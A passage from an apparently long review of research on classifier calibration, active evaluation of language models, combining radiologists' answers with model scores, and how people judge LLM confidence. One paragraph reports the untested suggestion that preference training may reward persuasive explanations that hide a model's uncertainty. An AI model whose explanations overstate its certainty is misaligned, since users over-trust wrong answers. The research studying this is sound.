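Active selection can only find problems in groups that the user has defined. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, show how large the missed problems can be. They trained a neural network to predict heart disease from patient records and corrected its scores with a standard method. After correction, the network had an ECE of only 0.74%, but it was still underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones.

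To measure this, Kelly and Smyth use the ECE formula with bins of age instead of bins of score. The result for the heart-disease model was 2.04%, nearly three times its ECE.

The difference can be much larger. Kelly and Smyth prove that a classifier with K classes can have an ECE of zero and a variable-based error of 0.5 − 1/(2K). With two classes, their construction amounts to a model that scores nearly every answer 0.75, is always right on younger patients and is right half the time on older ones. If the two age groups are the same size, overall accuracy is 75%, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. But they are 25 points too low for younger patients and 25 points too high for older ones. With ten classes, the variable-based error can reach 45 points.

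The two measures agree when a model is overconfident at every score and every age, because no errors cancel out. An income classifier trained on census data was like this at first, with both errors at 20.67%. A standard correction reduced ECE to 1.65% but left the error by age at 9.59%, and the model was still overconfident about people between 35 and 65. When Kelly and Smyth split people by age and corrected the scores separately in each group, the error by age fell to 2.11% and ECE barely changed, at 1.64%.

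This doesn't always happen. On Yelp reviews, an ordinary correction also removed most of the error by review length. But a user can't tell from ECE alone which case applies. The hospital can reuse its labels to check any variable it records, but it has to weight them to match the groups' real shares, because active selection takes more examples from some groups than others. With only a few labels per age bin, the measure will also come out too high, for the same reason that ECE does. Kelly and Smyth had thousands of labels. They also examined one variable at a time, so errors could still go undetected in combined groups such as older women.

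### When the labels are wrong or disputed

Wrong labels can also mislead active selection. If radiologists often misread one finding, the classifier will seem weak on it, and the method will send them more of those X-rays to label.

Smyth's group has since worked on labels that experts disagree about. In *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025) consider a hospital with five radiologists. The hospital takes their most common vote as the truth, but asking all five about every image costs too much. The aim is to predict that vote after asking as few of them as possible.

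Their model assigns each expert a hidden set of class probabilities for each image and learns how these correlate with one another and with the classifier's output. If two radiologists nearly always agree, asking the second adds little. For each new image, the method simulates the votes not yet collected and selects the expert whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the consensus. It stops when the estimated chance of getting the consensus wrong falls below a threshold the user sets. A hospital could use this stopping rule, unlike the success criterion in the 2021 paper. In the experiments, the actual error rates stayed below the threshold.

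On chest X-rays read by five radiologists, the method matched the consensus on every image using labels from an average of 2.55 radiologists, compared with 3.16 for an adapted earlier method. On colon images read by three pathologists, it needed labels from an average of 1.58, while the earlier method needed 1.82. To handle changing conditions, Kelly and colleagues had the method learn from only the 50 most recent images. When the images in one test suddenly became noisier, the method began requesting more expert labels and still made no errors. All of these tests used images, with few classes and few experts.

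If a hospital used these inferred labels to assess the classifier that helped produce them, it would partly be checking the classifier against itself, because the method relies on the classifier's output to predict the experts' votes and sometimes uses no expert votes at all. The method also can't detect mistakes that most of the radiologists share.

*Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* describes a Bayesian model, now in use at Meta, that estimates a classifier's performance by combining a few expert labels with many cheaper, less reliable crowd-sourced ones. Its estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and less variable than those from expert labels alone.

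### Active evaluation of language models

Most later work on language models estimates one overall figure instead of one for each group. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, often smaller than the tested one, to predict which individual examples the tested model is likely to do badly on. Those examples get a higher chance of selection. To correct the resulting bias, the method gives more weight to results from examples that were less likely to be selected. On text classification with Llama 2, a model from 2023, this typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling.

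The method failed in one case, on movie reviews, because of wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews where the tested model had the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabeled. Once they removed the reviews with high losses, the method worked again. They also provide an error estimate that a user can compute from a single run. With at least 100 labels, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error about 94% of the time in most runs.

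Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that this kind of reweighting did not beat random sampling when models wrote out full answers. They returned to groups, putting questions together when a smaller model's ten answers to each disagree to a similar extent. They then divide the labels by Jerzy Neyman's classical rule for estimating an overall average, which gives each group a share proportional to its size times the spread of results within it. Because the tested model's spread is unknown, they estimate it from the smaller model's answers and add a constant to keep the allocation from becoming too uneven. They fix the allocation in advance, whereas Ji and colleagues revise theirs after every label.

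This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling on four benchmarks. With GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels chosen this way gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random. On another benchmark, the method's squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, and an ideal allocation based on the true spreads would have reduced it to 82.8%. So with those groups, knowing the spreads perfectly would have reduced the error only slightly more, much as in the two-group example above.

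*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), from Smyth's group, is the later work closest to the 2021 method. A language model may succeed on a prompt in one run and fail in the next, so Kher, Wu and colleagues treat each prompt as a group and each run as a label. They keep the Beta posteriors and still choose prompts by expected reward, but the reward is now the expected drop in uncertainty about a summary of the whole benchmark, such as the number of prompts on which the model succeeds at least 95% of the time.

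A greedy version of this method, which uses posterior means instead of random draws, took 43% to 44% fewer runs than an even spread on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, and over 50% fewer on a set of conversation prompts. It saved almost no runs on harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them and no prompt was worth extra runs. Kher and colleagues still treat the prompts as independent, and they test only 15 tasks from one multi-step benchmark and 27 from the other.

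## From classifier scores to people's trust in language models

Once a hospital knows how accurate and well calibrated its classifier is, it still has to decide what to do when the classifier and a radiologist disagree. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) addresses this question. It came out in the same year as the assessment paper and, of the later studies covered here, is the closest to it in technique.

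### Combining a person's answer with a model's scores

The person names one class, while the classifier gives a probability for every class. Kerrigan and colleagues first correct the classifier's probabilities for overconfidence or underconfidence. They then estimate a confusion matrix for the person, in which φ_ij is the probability that the person answers i when the truth is j. If the person answers i and the corrected probability of class j is m_j, the combined probability of j is

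p(j) = φ_ij · m_j / Σ_k φ_ik · m_k

Suppose the classifier gives collapsed lung a probability of 0.60, pneumonia 0.30 and everything else 0.10, but the radiologist says pneumonia. She says pneumonia for 80% of patients who have it, 10% of those with a collapsed lung and 5% of the rest. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.24 for pneumonia, 0.06 for collapsed lung and 0.005 for everything else, so the combined probability of pneumonia is 0.79. If the classifier had given collapsed lung 0.95 and pneumonia 0.04, the products would be 0.095 and 0.032, and the combined prediction would be collapsed lung despite her answer.

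An overconfident classifier's answer therefore overrides the person's too often. Kerrigan and colleagues showed this by making a classifier more or less confident without changing any of its answers. The combination's error rate moved toward the classifier's as the classifier became overconfident, and toward the person's as it became underconfident.

They also offer a guarantee. Rewritten without the paper's odds ratios, it is that the combination's accuracy is at least the share of cases in which m_y + φ_hy ≥ 1, where y is the true class and h is the person's answer. This fails for a person with a strong bias toward one answer. Suppose 30% of cases are class A, the rest are class B, and the classifier always gives A 0.30 and B 0.70. The person answers A for 90% of the As and 80% of the Bs. The combination then always picks B and is right 70% of the time, but the guaranteed minimum is 83%.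 The proof works if the person's mistakes are roughly symmetric.

The method needs few labels because it starts from strong assumptions. Kerrigan and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior for the person's answers to each class, with its peak at the classifier's accuracy on its training data. They correct the classifier's scores with a single number, whose prior favors the classifier being overconfident. With ten classes, the matrix of the person's answers has 100 entries. Ten labels provide only about one per class, so most of the matrix still comes from the prior.

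The main test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with each photograph labelled by about 50 online workers. Kerrigan and colleagues picked one worker's answer at random for each photograph, so their "person" is a mixture of many people. This person was wrong on 4.62% of the photographs and a ResNet-164 network on 6.10%, but combining the two cut the error to 2.85%. When they used the network's answers without its probabilities, the combined error was 4.71%, no better than the person's.

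The 2.85% probably comes from thousands of labels, since the paper elsewhere reports 2.78% for the same network with 5,000. But with only about ten labels, the combination already beat both the person and the network. Ten labels also reduced the network's ECE from 2.98% to 1.95%, and 5,000 reduced it only to 1.89%, as one would expect if most of the improvement came from the prior. But on the noisiest images in a second dataset, where people were wrong 40% of the time, one combination had an ECE of 11.3% with ten labels and 8.0% with about 5,000.

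The formula also assumes that, once the true class is known, the person's answer reveals nothing more about the classifier's scores. This assumption fails when, for example, a blurred photograph confuses both. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) instead estimated the correlation between the members of a pair, using 28,997 classifications of noisy photographs by 145 people who also rated their confidence. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier and 0.7 between two people, so a classifier could be a more useful partner than a second person even if it was somewhat less accurate. On the noisiest photographs, adding people's confidence ratings raised the accuracy of the human–machine pairs from 73.8% to 74.8%.

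### What people infer from an explanation

In these studies, a formula weighs the two answers. Chatbot users have to do the weighing themselves, usually without seeing a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this.

They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each person 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers called this estimate human confidence. Two groups of questions were multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, with answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. The third group contained short trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, which is labeled GPT-4o in the paper. These models date from 2022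 to 2024 and are all now well out of date.

For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants did not see these probabilities.

The study compares model and human confidence using a calibration gap, which is the difference between their ECEs, and a discrimination gap, which is the difference between their AUCs. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three correct answers get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones get 0.7 and 0.5, the correct answer has higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

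In the first experiment, 122 people saw each model's default explanations. The table compares their confidence with each model's own. The "matched wording" columns come from a second experiment, described below.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people, default | ECE, people, matched wording | AUC, model | AUC, people, default | AUC, people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
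| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations did only a little better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The calibration gap is harder to interpret than the discrimination gap, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, which brought in many more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% accuracy would have had a sensible view of the model but still looked overconfident by 22 points. Testing a medical tool on a sample in which half the patients are ill creates the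 same problem. Even with this selection, the calibration gap for GPT-4o mini was only 0.024.

AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Someone who rates every answer 20 points too high gets the same AUC as someone who doesn't. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. This gap is the stronger evidence that the explanations left out information contained in the models' probabilities.

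The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included the model's answer and a request to explain it, but no request for the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two other causes, which they did not test. Training on human preferences may reward detailed, persuasive explanations, and a model that has already given an answer may go on to produce text that supports it.

### Longer explanations and more honest ones

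In the second experiment, 179 new participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The models wrote these explanations as instructed, beginning with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

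People trusted the answers more when the explanation sounded more certain or was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the stated certainty was assigned at random and so misled people about as often as it helped.

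Steyvers and colleagues then used the ratings they already had to estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They set two confidence thresholds for each model, 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5. They kept a rating only if the participant had seen "not sure" for confidence at or below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" for confidence between the two, or "sure" for confidence above the upper one. The matched-wording columns in the table come from these ratings, roughly a third of the total. Both gaps shrank for every model, and for GPT-4o mini people became better calibrated than the model itself.

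These results are somewhat optimistic, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best combination of AUC and ECE on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried, people's AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.69 and their ECE was 0.20 instead of 0.15. Both are still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

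The simulation may also understate how much honest wording could help. Participants saw "not sure" attached to answers at random, so they had no reason to learn to rely on it. People might come to take a model's wording more seriously if it consistently matched the model's confidence. But telling a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 correctly chose A, then wrote that the correct answer was D when told to explain briefly why it was unsure.

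After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants gave their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and 51% of their answers were correct, compared with 52% for GPT-3.5. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers but did not make their own more accurate, because most didn't know enough to find a better answer.

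This fits the earlier work on combining answers, where the person contributed real knowledge. A radiologist who learns that the classifier is unsure can look at the X-ray again. The study provides little evidence about such experts. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers, but self-rated knowledge is a weak test of expertise.

### Teaching models to state their confidence

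Matching the wording to the model's confidence required two prompts, one to get the probability and one to write the explanation. It would be simpler for the model to state a reliable confidence number with its answer. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tried to train GPT-4.1-mini (released in 2025) and Llama 3.1 70B (2024) to do this.

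Before training, both models mostly stated confidence of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95, whether they were right or wrong. To build better training targets, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and counted how many answers matched the most common one. They then looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement. On hard multiple-choice questions, eight matching answers out of ten might mean an accuracy of only 0.35, so the model would learn to give its most common answer with about that confidence. After training, it needs only one attempt at a question to state its confidence.

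On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, training reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUC from 0.53 to 0.76. The starting ECE was high partly because the test over-represented questions on which the model's answers varied. The model's most common answer was right on 23% of the test questions, compared with 46% of the full set. If the model had stated the same confidence on the full set, its ECE would have started at about 0.5. The model also had to reply with just a number and a confidence score, with no room for working, which probably explains why it did so badly.

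The labels in this procedure improved calibration but not discrimination. When Steyvers and colleagues instead trained the model to report its raw level of agreement, without using correct answers, AUC on GSM8K was 0.79, slightly better than with the labels. But ECE was 0.37, because the model often gave the same wrong answer ten times.

They also trained models on a second task, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task did not improve performance on the other, although it should have if the models could judge their own confidence in general. Training on comparisons left the average ECE of stated confidence unchanged and did not improve its AUC, and training on stated confidence did not make comparisons more reliable.

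Training on both tasks together worked better. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on three kinds of question that were not in the training data.

| Test | ECE, before | ECE, stated confidence only | ECE, both tasks | AUC, before | AUC, stated confidence only | AUC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
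| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Discrimination improved on all three, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. Its questions had only two options, and the model may have learned from harder questions to state too little confidence on easier ones. Llama was also worse at comparisons after joint training than after training on comparisons alone.

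The medical questions come from independent work by Griot and colleagues, who argued in *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025) that models are poor at estimating how likely their own answers are to be right. GPT-4.1-mini's results before fine-tuning agree with this, and fine-tuning reduced the problem without removing it. So a model newer than those in the trust study still stated misleading confidence by default. The fine-tuning study had no human participants and therefore did not test whether better confidence estimates would change what users believe. Its results also don't show how today's much stronger models behave.

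### How much the later studies owe to the 2021 paper

The assessment paper and the trust study share two authors, Smyth and Steyvers, and both acknowledge the same National Science Foundation award, number 1900644. Ji and colleagues wrote in the assessment paper that a score can be viewed as "a model's own estimate of its accuracy", and the trust study treats scores the same way. The trust study examines whether that estimate reaches the user, and both papers check that estimate with ECE.

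But neither idea was specific to the 2021 paper. The trust study cites papers from 2015 and 2017 for ECE, uses other groups' method for reading a language model's confidence, and compares AUC to measures that psychologists use for people's insight into their own knowledge. Its preprint does not cite the 2021 paper, nor do the human–machine combination paper and the fine-tuning study.

The trust study also uses neither active labelling nor Beta posteriors, which were the new parts of the 2021 method. It didn't need active labelling, because nearly all the correct answers came with the questions, but Beta posteriors would have helped. The study gives no error bars for ECE, so a reader can't tell whether the 0.024 calibration gap for GPT-4o mini is more than noise. Drawing accuracies from a posterior for each bin, as Ji and colleagues did, would have given a range for the gap, with some adjustment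 because each participant rated 40 answers.

The fine-tuning study is a little closer to the 2021 paper because it sorts questions by level of agreement and measures accuracy at each level, much like estimating accuracy in each score bin. But it uses plain proportions from thousands of questions with known answers, so it doesn't have the shortage of labels that motivated the 2021 paper. A separate 2025 NSF grant for work on human–AI decisions also funded it.

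The studies of trust and stated confidence come from the same long collaboration as the 2021 work and ask a related question, but they could have been written without its assessment method. It is therefore too strong to say that the 2021 work underlies them. The work of Kerrigan and colleagues has more in common with that method. It uses a Dirichlet model of a confusion matrix, takes its prior from the classifier, and aims to do well with ten labels. The clearest continuation is the sequential evaluation method of Kher and colleagues, which keeps both the posteriors and the active selection.
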